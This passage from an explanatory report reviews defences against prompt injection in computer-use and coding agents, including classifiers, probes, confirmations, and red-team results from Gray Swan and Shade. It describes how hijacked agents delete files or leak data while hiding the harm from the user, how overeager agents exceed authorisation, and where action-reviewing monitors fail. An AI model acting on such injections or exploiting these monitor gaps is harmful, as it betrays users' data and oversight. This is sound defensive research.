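None of the studies above measured how quickly people stopped a hijacked agent, and the times they do report are for reviewing finished work. In the programming experiment, participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three user studies on computer-use agents' records of their reasoning and actions. Their new design for these records helped people find errors faster but didn't meaningfully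 improve their accuracy.

An agent can do damage much faster than that. If a single click can do the harm, for example by sending a message, the only warning may be what the agent did just before. A harness that runs several actions from one reply leaves even less time between them.

Once the agent has completed an action, the value of stopping it depends on whether the user can reverse that action. The attacker's goals in *VPI-Bench* include deleting local files, deleting chat messages, and emailing sensitive data from the user's online storage. A user with a backup can restore a deleted file, but nobody can reliably recall an email. Some of the attacks upload a file and then delete the local copy. Pressing the key between those two steps would prevent the deletion but would be too late to keep the file private.

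*Securing Computer-Use Agents* treats interruption as one of several controls. It recommends that the agent show its plan before consequential work begins and ask for confirmation before an irreversible or ambiguous step. Payments, deletions, permission changes and messages to other people may need different rules, and the developer should choose one for each. Confirmation suits quick, irreversible actions because the agent waits for the person before acting. An abort key is more useful for long tasks that go wrong gradually.

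### Working in the background

On macOS 15 or later, Cowork works in background windows by default, which makes it less likely that anyone is watching. The user can do other things on the same computer, and Claude generally waits if they are typing. Anthropic also says that Claude keeps working when the user steps away, as long as the computer is awake and the Claude app is open.

When an agent takes over the screen, the user can see it working from the moving pointer and changing windows. When Claude works in the background, the user may be looking at an unrelated document while it reads a malicious message and acts on it. Anthropic advises users to monitor Claude's work, especially early on, but the background mode exists so that they can do something else. OpenAI suggests running Codex in the background for narrowly defined tasks, and tells users to stay present for tasks involving accounts,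 payments or security settings.

Background work also complicates the choice of key. In the command-line version of Claude Code, the other apps are hidden and the user is probably not typing much, so pressing Esc most likely means "stop". But someone writing a document while Claude works in another window may press Esc to close a menu. If Esc stopped Claude from any window, they would stop it by accident, and if Claude kept the keypress from reaching the app, the menu would stay open. Anthropic's help page for Cowork doesn't address this.

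Users who would rather watch can choose the "Full control" setting, where Claude takes over the screen, but then they can't easily do other work on the computer. In background mode, a request to use the full screen may bring the user's attention back. Otherwise, an unattended agent depends on defences that don't need an observer, such as app approvals and detectors that can stop it automatically.

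## Checks on what the model reads and does

An agent has to read a customer's message to answer it, even if the message contains an injected instruction, so developers can't hide the window. They can instead train the model to resist such instructions, inspect what it reads, review what it is about to do, or ask the user to approve the action.

### Training the model to resist

In resistance training, developers expose the model to injected instructions and reward it for keeping to the user's task. The trained model still receives the injection but should act as it would have without it. Training adds no delay or extra prompts when the agent runs. But if the training fails and the model obeys an injection, it usually doesn't report it.

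According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), which gives no figures, most attacks on ChatGPT try to make it send private information from a conversation to a third party, and most of those OpenAI knows of fail because the trained model refuses. TechInformed reported that OpenAI gave the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas a newly trained model after the company's own automated attacks uncovered a new class of injection. Such training tends to follow attacks already found. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams on the web, would probably never be fully solved (Fortune, 2025).

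*VPI-Bench*, first published in June 2025, tested defences on models from 2024 and 2025. The training and extra protective layer in Anthropic's computer-use agent gave only partial protection, so Cao and colleagues also added a warning to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. They tested this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a computer-use agent and with three browser-use agents. Attacks succeeded less often for some combinations of agent and platform and more often for others, with no significant effect overall.

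This isn't very surprising, since a warning is just more text in the same context as the attack. Newer models may follow such warnings more often, but a developer would need to test that before relying on it.

### Probes on incoming content

A prompt injection probe inspects content entering the model's context and flags instructions that were likely injected. It has to run throughout the task. When Cao and colleagues moved the injection from an early screenshot to a later one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more vulnerable and Claude 3.7 Sonnet less vulnerable, but the attack's success rates remained high for both.

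Developers also have to decide what happens after the probe flags something. In Anthropic's computer use tool, a flag prompts Claude to check whether the instruction came from the user. Anthropic says this doesn't suit some uses, such as agents that run without a person, and lets developers opt out by contacting support. Google's equivalent for its Gemini models blocks execution instead.

Blocking interrupts the task on every false alarm, whereas a warning lets the task continue but relies on the judgement of the model that the attacker is trying to influence.

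OpenAI doubts that filters can catch the more developed attacks, which increasingly resemble the tricks that scammers use on people. Its example is a 2025 email that looked like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring and asked the assistant to submit an employee's name and address to a supposed compliance system. The attack worked half the time with one particular user request. A filter that reads only the email can't tell whether the compliance system is genuine. OpenAI compares catching such attacks to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

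### A detector for screenshots

*SnapGuard*, published in April 2026, tries to detect injections from the screenshot alone, without running a large model. It combines two signals. The first is how much the sharpness of detail varies across the image:

φ(x) = E[‖∇x‖²] − (E[‖∇x‖])²

Here ‖∇x‖ is how abruptly the brightness changes at a pixel, and E is the average over all pixels. The researchers found that malicious screenshots tend to vary less than ordinary ones, so SnapGuard treats any value below 4,450 as suspicious.

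SnapGuard's second signal is text. It inverts the near-white parts of the image, which can reveal faint writing, and runs text recognition on both the original and the inverted version. It then searches the recognised text for requests to click something, follow a link, enter a password or override earlier instructions.

The researchers tested SnapGuard on 948 harmless samples and 2,185 malicious ones from eight published attacks. The table compares it with GPT-4o, which they prompted to act as a detector.

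| Samples | Flagged by SnapGuard | Flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless embedded images | 4% | 0% |
| Harmless screenshots | 14% | 0% |
| EIA (elements injected into the page's code) | 80% | 80% |
| Pop-ups | 70% | 84% |
| WASP (posts by ordinary users) | 71% | 92% |
| VPI-Bench, browser use | 82% | 89% |
| VPI-Bench, computer use | 81% | 93% |
| WebInject (altered pixels) | 53% | 0% |
| VisualWebArena, embedded images | 75% | 4% |
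| VisualWebArena, screenshots | 13% | 0% |

On average, SnapGuard detected 66% of attacks and GPT-4o detected 55%. SnapGuard's F1 score was also slightly higher, 0.75 compared with 0.71. But its advantage comes entirely from the last three attacks, which alter images. On the other five, GPT-4o did at least as well and raised no false alarms.

SnapGuard takes 1.81 seconds per image without a graphics processor, compared with 14.5 seconds for GPT-4o. Over a task with 20 screenshots, SnapGuard adds 36 seconds instead of nearly five minutes.

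The false alarms are a bigger problem. If they were independent, a harmless task with 20 screenshots would have a 95% chance of triggering at least one. The real chance may be lower, because screenshots from the same task look alike. Attacks are also far rarer in ordinary use than in the test. If 100 of every 100,000 screenshots contained an attack, SnapGuard would raise about 66 correct alarms and 14,000 false ones.

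The attacks were fixed in advance. The researchers leave to future work stronger protection against adaptive attackers, who revise their attacks after seeing how the target responds.

### Reviewing an action before it runs

Claude Code's auto mode uses a probe to check incoming data and a classifier to review actions, so users don't have to approve each one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced auto mode as the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from August, and an October update extended it to most Claude apps.

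Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the probe scans files, web pages, shell output and results from connected tools, and adds a warning to anything suspicious before Claude receives it. When Claude requests an action, Claude Code checks whether the action needs review. Reading a file doesn't, and neither does editing one inside the project folder, where the user can inspect the change later. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to the classifier.

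The classifier is a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the original version. It receives the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, which are structured requests for actions. Claude Code removes the tool results because injected text arrives in them. It also removes Claude's explanations, so that a hijacked agent's justification for a harmful action can't influence the classifier.

Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to an outside address, and Claude tries to do so. The classifier never receives the file, but it can detect that the user didn't ask for this and block the action.

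The classifier loses some useful context because it doesn't see Claude's messages or the tool results. If a user asks Claude to cancel "my job" and Claude names a particular job, the classifier has no way to check whether Claude looked it up or made it up. But when Anthropic included the messages and results, the classifier caught fewer actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. When it was given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested.

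The review has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs on the side of blocking. The second reasons more carefully about anything the first flags.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff, share wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that exceeded the user's wishes, share missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, share missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

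The second stage removes most false alarms but lets through more of the dangerous actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic has since added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, including sending code or secrets to outsiders. To run one of these actions, the user has to leave auto mode or enter the command themselves.

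These tests mostly concern overeager agents, and none measures how often an injection gets through. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, came closer to measuring this by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic improved the classifier in response, and the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never received, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

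Clicks are probably harder to review than commands. A shell command usually shows what it will do, but a click is only a pair of coordinates. Without the screenshot, a classifier can't tell whether the click lands on "Cancel" or "Pay", and Anthropic doesn't explain how auto mode handles this. Google's newer models attach a stated intention to each action, which could help a reviewer. But the model writing that intention may itself have been hijacked, and Anthropic chose to remove this kind of explanation.

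### Asking the person

A confirmation request shows the person an action and waits for a yes or no. It fails if the person approves without reading or can't tell that the action is harmful.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they seem to pay more attention to occasional, substantial questions than to frequent, minor ones. The high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe.

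Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment, where one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects, but the decline during a session still suggests that repeated prompts make people less attentive.

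People also turn off permission prompts. About half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Prompting too often may therefore lead users to disable confirmation entirely.

Auto mode is designed to limit the disruption from false alarms. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of actions and the errors are independent, only about 13% of tasks with 500 reviewed actions would finish without a false alarm. When an action is blocked, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer route instead of stopping. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person for approval, or ends the process if nobody is available. These limits also keep a hijacked agent from trying indefinitely.

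### When two layers multiply protection

For an injection to get past auto mode, the probe has to miss it or its warning has to fail, Claude has to obey it, and the classifier has to allow the resulting action. For attacks that the probe misses, the chance of success is

P(probe misses) × P(Claude obeys | probe misses) × P(classifier allows | probe misses and Claude obeys)

The vertical bar means "given that". The last two probabilities apply only to attacks that got through the earlier stages, and those attacks may be unusually good at getting through the next stage.

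Suppose the probe misses 10% of injections and the classifier allows 10% of the harmful actions they cause. Even if Claude obeyed every injection, only 1% would get past both layers, provided the layers' errors were unrelated. If both layers missed the same attacks, 10% would get through and the second layer would add no protection.

Anthropic's experiment with the paid testers allows a rough check of whether a different pair of layers, the person and the classifier, make unrelated errors. If they did, about 100 of the 1,053 dangerous commands would have got past both, but 110 did. The testers were a weaker check on the commands that the classifier missed. They refused only six of those 116, or 5%, compared with 13.6% of all the dangerous commands, though six is a small number.

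Anthropic has good reason to expect the probe and the classifier to fail separately, because the classifier never receives the injected text. But they can both miss an attack when the planted content looks ordinary and the resulting action looks like what the user asked for. For example, if someone has changed the account number on an invoice the user wants to pay, there may be no instruction for the probe to detect, and the payment matches the request.

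The classifier also relies on the user's messages coming from the user. When Claude delegates part of a task to another agent, Claude's instructions take the place of the user's messages, so everything in them looks authorised to the classifier. Auto mode therefore reviews the instructions when Claude delegates. It also reviews the other agent's actions before Claude receives the results, in case an injection has hijacked that agent.

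The complete system stopped every attack in an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned. However, Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that an outside researcher later got past it in 10 of 15 attempts, using attacks that weren't in the evaluation.

### Google's safeguards in Gemini 3.5 Flash

Google added computer use to Gemini 3.5 Flash in June 2026. *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash* (Quiros, 2026) describes training the model to resist prompt injection specifically in computer use, and two optional safeguards for businesses. One asks the user to confirm sensitive or irreversible actions, and the other stops the task when it detects an injection.

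| Safeguard | Default | Can the developer change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance training | Part of the model | No |
| Confirmation of sensitive actions | On | Yes, for some types of action |
| Injection detection in screenshots | Off | Yes |

The confirmation rules cover payments, health and government records, messages, new accounts, changes to files, privacy prompts and legal agreements. Even if a developer switches off a rule, the model may still ask for confirmation.

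The model can only request a confirmation, and the developer's harness has to prompt the user and wait for the answer. In Google's sample code, the function for this step prints the explanation and continues automatically, so a developer has to replace it with one that asks the user.

Google also suggests a system prompt that tells the model when to stop and ask the user. The model should do all the preparation, such as filling in a form or writing a message, and ask just before the final click. The user then answers one question and can see exactly what they are approving. But this relies on the model following the system prompt, which an injection may prevent.

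Google's guide gives no detection or false alarm rate for the screenshot scanner, so it is unclear how much a developer gains by turning it on, or how often it would interrupt a harmless task. The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen* noted that Google also hadn't published research or test results to support its claims about the training.

### OpenAI's focus on limiting the damage

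OpenAI expects some injections to succeed, so it also tries to limit what they can do. It compares an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. Some customers will lie, so the employer caps refunds instead of relying on the worker to spot every lie.

OpenAI uses an older security method called source-sink analysis. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, such as a web page, and a sink is an ability that could be dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending data to a third party. An attack needs both, so a developer who can't remove the source can put a check on the sink.

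Safe Url is designed to detect when ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. It either shows the user the information and asks for approval, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to try another way. OpenAI describes a narrow guarantee that the agent shouldn't quietly leak the user's data through a web address. The page may still contain misleading or harmful instructions.

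OpenAI also has the ChatGPT agent ask for confirmation before a purchase, and lets Atlas users start the agent signed out of websites. While it is signed out, an injected instruction can't make it use their accounts.

Developers who build their own agents can impose stricter limits. In one of OpenAI's examples, the agent finds the code for collecting a parcel. The harness allows only screenshots and left clicks on a single control, and blocks the page's network requests. Just before clicking, it checks the position again in case the page has changed since approval.

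For even simpler tasks, OpenAI offers a system called Decisions, in which the model chooses from a list of complete actions the developer has written. An injection could still make the model choose the wrong action, such as sending a billing question to technical support, but it couldn't add an action to the list. The protection is strong, but it works only when the developer knows all the possible actions in advance.

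### Separating planning from reading

Auto mode keeps untrusted text away from the model that reviews actions. A stricter design also keeps it away from the model that chooses them. SA-CUA, the research system that blacks out untrusted parts of the screen, uses this design. Its main model plans the actions, and its second model reads the untrusted text.

If r is the user's request, s_t is the trusted part of the screen and s_u is the untrusted part, the planner's next action is

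a = planner(r, s_t, v), where v = reader(s_u)

Even if injected text takes over the reader completely, it can affect the planner only through the value v, which must be of the requested type. If v is a date, the attacker can supply a false date but can't tell the planner to open a terminal. This limit holds as long as the system has correctly identified which parts of the screen are untrusted.

Even with this guarantee, v can be false. A false email address would satisfy it, and sending a confidential file to that address could be all the attacker wants. SA-CUA therefore also checks answers against trusted sources, even though this prevents it from completing many ordinary tasks.

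The design also makes it harder for the agent to handle surprises. If an unfamiliar error message appears in an untrusted window, the planner can't read it and has to send the reader the right query about it. Some requests are incompatible with the design. A user who asks an agent to follow the installation steps on a web page wants it to obey text that someone else wrote, which the separation prevents.

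## What tests of recent agents show

Most agents today use the same model to read untrusted content and choose actions, so they depend on that model's resistance to injection and on the checks around it. Developers report the effectiveness of these defences in system cards, the documents they publish with a new model to describe its abilities and risks.

### The newest models

OpenAI's recent figures show that its models resist direct injection, where the attacker writes to the model, better than indirect injection, where the attacker plants instructions in content the model reads. Cross reported in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol a robustness score of 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. If these scores are the shares of attacks that failed, about one direct attack in 10,000 succeeded, compared with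 about one indirect attack in 35. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) described a similar gap for an earlier model. Injection through the screen is usually indirect, so the lower score is usually the relevant one.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test reported. However, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Refusing a user's request is a separate ability from ignoring instructions injected by a third party. Pogorelec's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, a budget model from October, also improved at ignoring such commands.

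The evidence on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon comes from PromptArmor, an AI security company with an interest in finding weaknesses. Its *FrontierBreach* benchmark consists of long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor says this is the only known benchmark with a successful attack on the model. If so, Gemini 4 Carbon would have scored perfectly on every other known benchmark even though a working attack existed.

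These results can't be used to rank the three companies' models, because the tests used different attacks and tasks. For a fairer comparison, one outside organisation would need to run the same attacks on every company's models.

### A public competition

Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, comes closest to providing this. It held its public injection competition six times between late 2025 and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* gives the results of an early round, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models.

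Each scenario started with an agent partway through a harmless task, about to read something the participant had written. To succeed, the participant usually had to get the agent to take a specified harmful action and give the user no sign of it in its final reply. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the reply. Participants succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

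The second condition lowers these rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but in nearly half of those its reply contained some sign of the problem. A user who reads such a reply might notice, though only after the agent has acted.

Across all models, attacks succeeded in 4.82% of attempts on agents that call software tools, 3.13% on computer-use agents and 2.51% on coding agents. The rate for computer use ranged from 1.1% for Opus 4.5 to 16.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks on both models succeeded more often in computer use than in tool calling.

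Participants kept succeeding at a fairly steady rate throughout the competition, even against the strongest models, so they apparently didn't run out of working attacks. A model's general ability predicted its resistance poorly. The correlation between a model's score on a hard science test and the success rate of attacks against it was −0.31, which was not statistically significant with so few models.

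The organisers also tested every model against 2,679 attacks that had already succeeded. Of these, the 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. A benchmark built mostly from attacks on weak models would therefore make a strong model look safer than it is.

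### Fable 5.1 on the Gray Swan benchmark

Gray Swan has turned attacks from later rounds into a fixed benchmark with 37 scenarios. It chose 1,804 attacks that worked on many models, which partly addresses the problem of weak attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts.

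| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Fable 5.1 is no longer the newest version. Anthropic announced its successor on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most robust model from another developer, with a rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts. Most of the others had rates between 24% and 53%.

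Fable 5.1's weakest area was the graphical interface. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded in 4.1% of cases in computer use, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. This fits the earlier argument that a screenshot is a harder case than labelled text, but the evidence is weak because only five attacks succeeded in 7,124 runs across all three settings. One or two more or fewer would noticeably change the figure for computer use.

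The comparison between companies is also complicated. The Claude models ran without defences specific to prompt injection, while Anthropic understands that the other models ran on their public services, which may have extra safeguards. Anthropic also left out any model that participants had attacked in the competitions, a reasonable correction for the Claude models because attacks tend to work best on the models they were written for.

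Some of Fable 5.1's answers came from the older Claude Opus 4.8, which can answer instead when Anthropic's classifiers flag a request for hacking or dangerous biology. This happened in 23% of runs on the benchmark. The switch mattered a great deal in other tests but made no visible difference in this one, with one success in 1,653 runs answered by Opus 4.8 and four in 5,471 answered by Fable 5.1.

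### An attacker trained on the test scenarios

The benchmark's attacks are fixed, so they can't respond to a model's behaviour. Shade, also from Gray Swan, is an automated adaptive attacker that improves its attacks using search, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and ideas from human testers. Anthropic ran 2,800 Shade attempts against each set-up, 200 in each of 14 computer-use scenarios.

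For each set-up, the table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. "Thinking" means the model reasons in writing before it acts.

| Model | Attempts, no probes | Scenarios, no probes | Attempts, with probes | Scenarios, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, thinking | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Fable 5, thinking | 2.50% | 6 of 14 | 1.93% | 5 of 14 |
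| Opus 5, thinking | 0.18% | 1 of 14 | 0.18% | 1 of 14 |
| Opus 5, no thinking | 3.57% | 4 of 14 | 3.29% | 5 of 14 |
| Sonnet 5, thinking | 2.25% | 4 of 14 | 1.46% | 4 of 14 |
| Sonnet 5, no thinking | 4.86% | 7 of 14 | 1.04% | 4 of 14 |

Two attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1, and the older fallback model answered in one of them. Five succeeded against Opus 5 with thinking. Anthropic says the difference between the two models is too small to distinguish from chance, but both were clearly more robust than Fable 5.

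Probes cut successful attacks by almost four-fifths on Sonnet 5 with thinking turned off, but by less than a quarter on Fable 5 and hardly at all on Opus 5. Almost no attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 even without probes, so its unchanged rate isn't evidence that the probes failed.

Thinking had a larger effect on Opus 5, where the rate per attempt was about 20 times higher without it. Earlier system cards probably made the Claude 5 models look safer without thinking than they were, at least in computer use. Gray Swan found that its runs labelled "without thinking" for these models had used thinking because a default setting had changed. The figures above are corrected.

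Computer-use agents did much worse against Shade seven months before the Fable 5.1 results. In Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 11 of 14 scenarios (78.6%) without safeguards and 8 of 14 (57.1%) with them.

The size of the improvement depends on the measure. Without safeguards, the attack success rate per attempt fell from 17.8% for Opus 4.6 to 0.07% for Fable 5.1, a factor of about 250. The number of scenarios breached fell from 11 to 2, a factor of 5.5. The rate per attempt is more relevant when an attacker gets a single chance, and the number of scenarios when the attacker can keep trying. Both drops are too large to be luck, though changes to the attacker between the two tests could account for part of them.

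With only 14 scenarios, the results can be generalised only to a limited extent. If the scenarios were a random sample of everything people do with such agents, a result of 2 out of 14 would be compatible with a true share of about 4% to 40%. They aren't a random sample, so the real uncertainty is greater.

### Why 2.5% per attempt doesn't breach everything

The two measures also reveal something about where the weaknesses are. If each attempt had the same independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be

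1 − (1 − p)^200

For Fable 5 without probes, p is 0.025, which gives 1 − 0.975^200 ≈ 0.994. Shade should therefore have breached about 99% of the 14 scenarios, but it breached six.

The mistake is in assuming that every scenario is equally vulnerable. If scenario i has its own chance p_i, the expected share of the 14 scenarios breached is

S = (1/14) × Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^200]

Suppose attacks never work in eight of the scenarios and work 5.8% of the time in the other six. The average over all 14 is still about 2.5%, but S is now 6/14, or 43%, which matches the observed value. The actual probabilities surely vary more than this, but successes must be clustered in some scenarios in a similar way.

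The clustering is even clearer for Opus 5 with thinking. All five successful attempts were in the same scenario, whereas five successes scattered at random would have fallen in about four scenarios on average. Fable 5.1 had only two successes, which are too few to show a pattern.

Successful attacks can cluster for two reasons. Some tasks may be more dangerous than others. In *VPI-Bench*, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was far more likely to follow an injected request when the user had asked it to reply to messages. The attacker may also find a weakness in one scenario and keep exploiting it, which would produce many successes. Shade is designed to learn, so both are likely, and the published totals are not enough to tell them apart.

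The 2.5% average therefore describes hardly anyone's actual risk. In the simplified example, people face no risk from these attacks if their task resembles one of the eight safe scenarios, and a risk of about 1 in 17 each time if it resembles one of the other six, but they can't easily tell which group their task is in.

When successful attacks are clustered, fixing one weak scenario may stop most of them and greatly improve the average. But developers would learn little from the new average about tasks outside the test, which may have weak spots of their own.

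### Coding with a stronger attacker

Coding agents read terminal output and run commands, so tests of them are relevant to prompt injection through the terminal even when no screenshot is involved. In the February tests, Shade never succeeded in its coding scenarios against Opus 4.6, even with 200 attempts and no safeguards, which made prompt injection in coding look almost solved.

Gray Swan has since built a stronger version of Shade for coding by training it for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic ran both versions on the same 40 scenarios, again with 200 attempts at each scenario. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded against each model with thinking on.

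| Model | Earlier attacker, no probes | Earlier attacker, with probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Changing the attacker made far more difference than changing from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. Without probes, the attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% with the earlier attacker to 90.93% with the later one, and Opus 5 went from second best of the four models to worst. Low rates with the earlier attacker were mainly due to that attacker's weakness.

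Sonnet 5, which sits below Opus 5 in Anthropic's range, resisted prompt injection best when tested without probes. The competition results also showed no reliable link between a model's ability and its resistance.

Probes cut the stronger attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80% per attempt, but the number of scenarios it breached fell only from 38 to 36 out of 40. In a typical scenario, an attacker needs about eight attempts on average with probes, compared with about two without them. This is a substantial obstacle for someone who can send only one email. An attacker with 200 attempts will usually still get through, although more attempts give the defender more chances to notice.

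Anthropic regards the stronger attacker as a stress test rather than a forecast. Gray Swan trained it on the same 40 scenarios it was then tested on, and a real attacker wouldn't know the target's set-up so well. The earlier attacker had a similar advantage but succeeded much less often, so that advantage doesn't explain the difference in their success rates.

The fallback to Opus 4.8 matters much more here. The hacking classifier sent about 64% of the requests meant for Fable 5.1 to the older model. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, so every successful attack was against Opus 4.8. With the earlier attacker, the classifier diverted 95% of requests, so that result was almost entirely a test of Opus 4.8.

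The classifier meant to stop users from misusing Fable for hacking also makes the product more vulnerable to prompt injection, because it switches the conversation to a less resistant model. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

The perfect record on 2,826 requests is encouraging, but the classifier had already removed the requests that looked most like hacking, which may have included the strongest attacks. To find out how well Fable 5.1 resists injections by itself, someone would have to run the same test without the fallback, but for security reasons Anthropic now requires outside testers to keep its blocking classifiers on.

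These results also seem to conflict with the Gray Swan benchmark, where Fable 5.1 did worse in computer use than in coding, whereas against Shade it did far better in computer use. The fallback explains part of this difference. Gray Swan has also strengthened the coding attacker, and Anthropic reports no similar change for computer use. It would be unwise to conclude from either test that one kind of agent is safer.

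### Browsers and auto mode

Anthropic's own browser test is closer to a product that people use, because it runs the models inside Cowork, the general office agent. It covers 110 environments that were not used in the models' training. The attacks reach the model through screenshots or through a tool that reads the page. Professional attackers developed these attacks against the older Claude Opus 4.7, and each model then faced ten attempts per environment.

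The test compares the model without injection safeguards to the model in auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that reviews actions. Cowork always has the probes on, so the set-up without safeguards doesn't exist in the product.

| Model | Attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios, no safeguards | Attempts, auto mode | Scenarios, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
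| Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 0.09% | 1 of 110 |

Successful attacks cluster in a few environments here too. If each attempt had independently had a 2.64% chance of success, attacks would have breached about 26 of the 110 environments within ten attempts each, but they breached only ten.

Of the 29 successful attempts against Fable 5.1 without safeguards, 21 came after a fallback to an older model, which was Opus 4.8 in 20 cases. The attackers had practised on the version just before Opus 4.8, so their attacks may have suited it especially well. The one attack that got through auto mode also followed a fallback to Opus 4.8. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and says all were in low-severity scenarios.

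This is good evidence that auto mode stops attacks of this kind. It doesn't show how much the probes and the classifier each contributed, because they were only switched on together. It also doesn't show how well auto mode would stop an attacker who had practised against it.

Even for similar attacks, if none succeed in n independent trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). For 1,100 attempts, that is 0.27%. But attempts in the same environment tend to succeed or fail together, so it is safer to count environments, and by that count attacks could still work in up to about 2.7% of comparable environments.

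### What happens when the attacker responds

*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned evaluation in which an outside firm tested auto mode on 72 scenarios, ten times each, and recorded no failures. Security researcher Johann Rehberger later got past auto mode in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts.

These two results are compatible. The firm measured how often a particular set of attacks worked, while Rehberger looked for one that did. Even a few successes in a small sample show that the defence can fail, but the sample is too small to estimate how often auto mode fails in ordinary use, when most of the content it encounters doesn't come from an attacker.

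*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025) tested other published defences against attackers who adapted to them. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, the new attacks easily got past defences that had reported attack success rates of 0%. In a much smaller test with Gemini 3.5 Flash, an attack method called SIR raised the attack success rate from 8% to 28% on 50 tasks, a difference of ten tasks.

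Anthropic also warns that fixed collections of known attacks can give a false sense of security. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) presents an automated attacker trained through self-play, in which a system improves by competing against other models or versions of itself. OpenAI says it built the attacker partly because its latest models score so well on the commonly used tests that the tests can no longer distinguish a good defence from a better one.

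Tests that use an adaptive attacker probably overestimate what a casual attacker will do. Shade is given 200 attempts and full information about the scenario, and nobody is there to notice its failures. Someone who plants a comment on a website usually has none of these advantages. A fixed test, however, probably underestimates what a determined attacker could do.

A useful report would include both, along with the number of attempts and whether the attacker trained on the test scenarios. Anthropic's cards now give most of this. A score such as 97.13% on its own could come from a strong model facing strong attacks or a mediocre one facing weak attacks.

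### Developers as examiners

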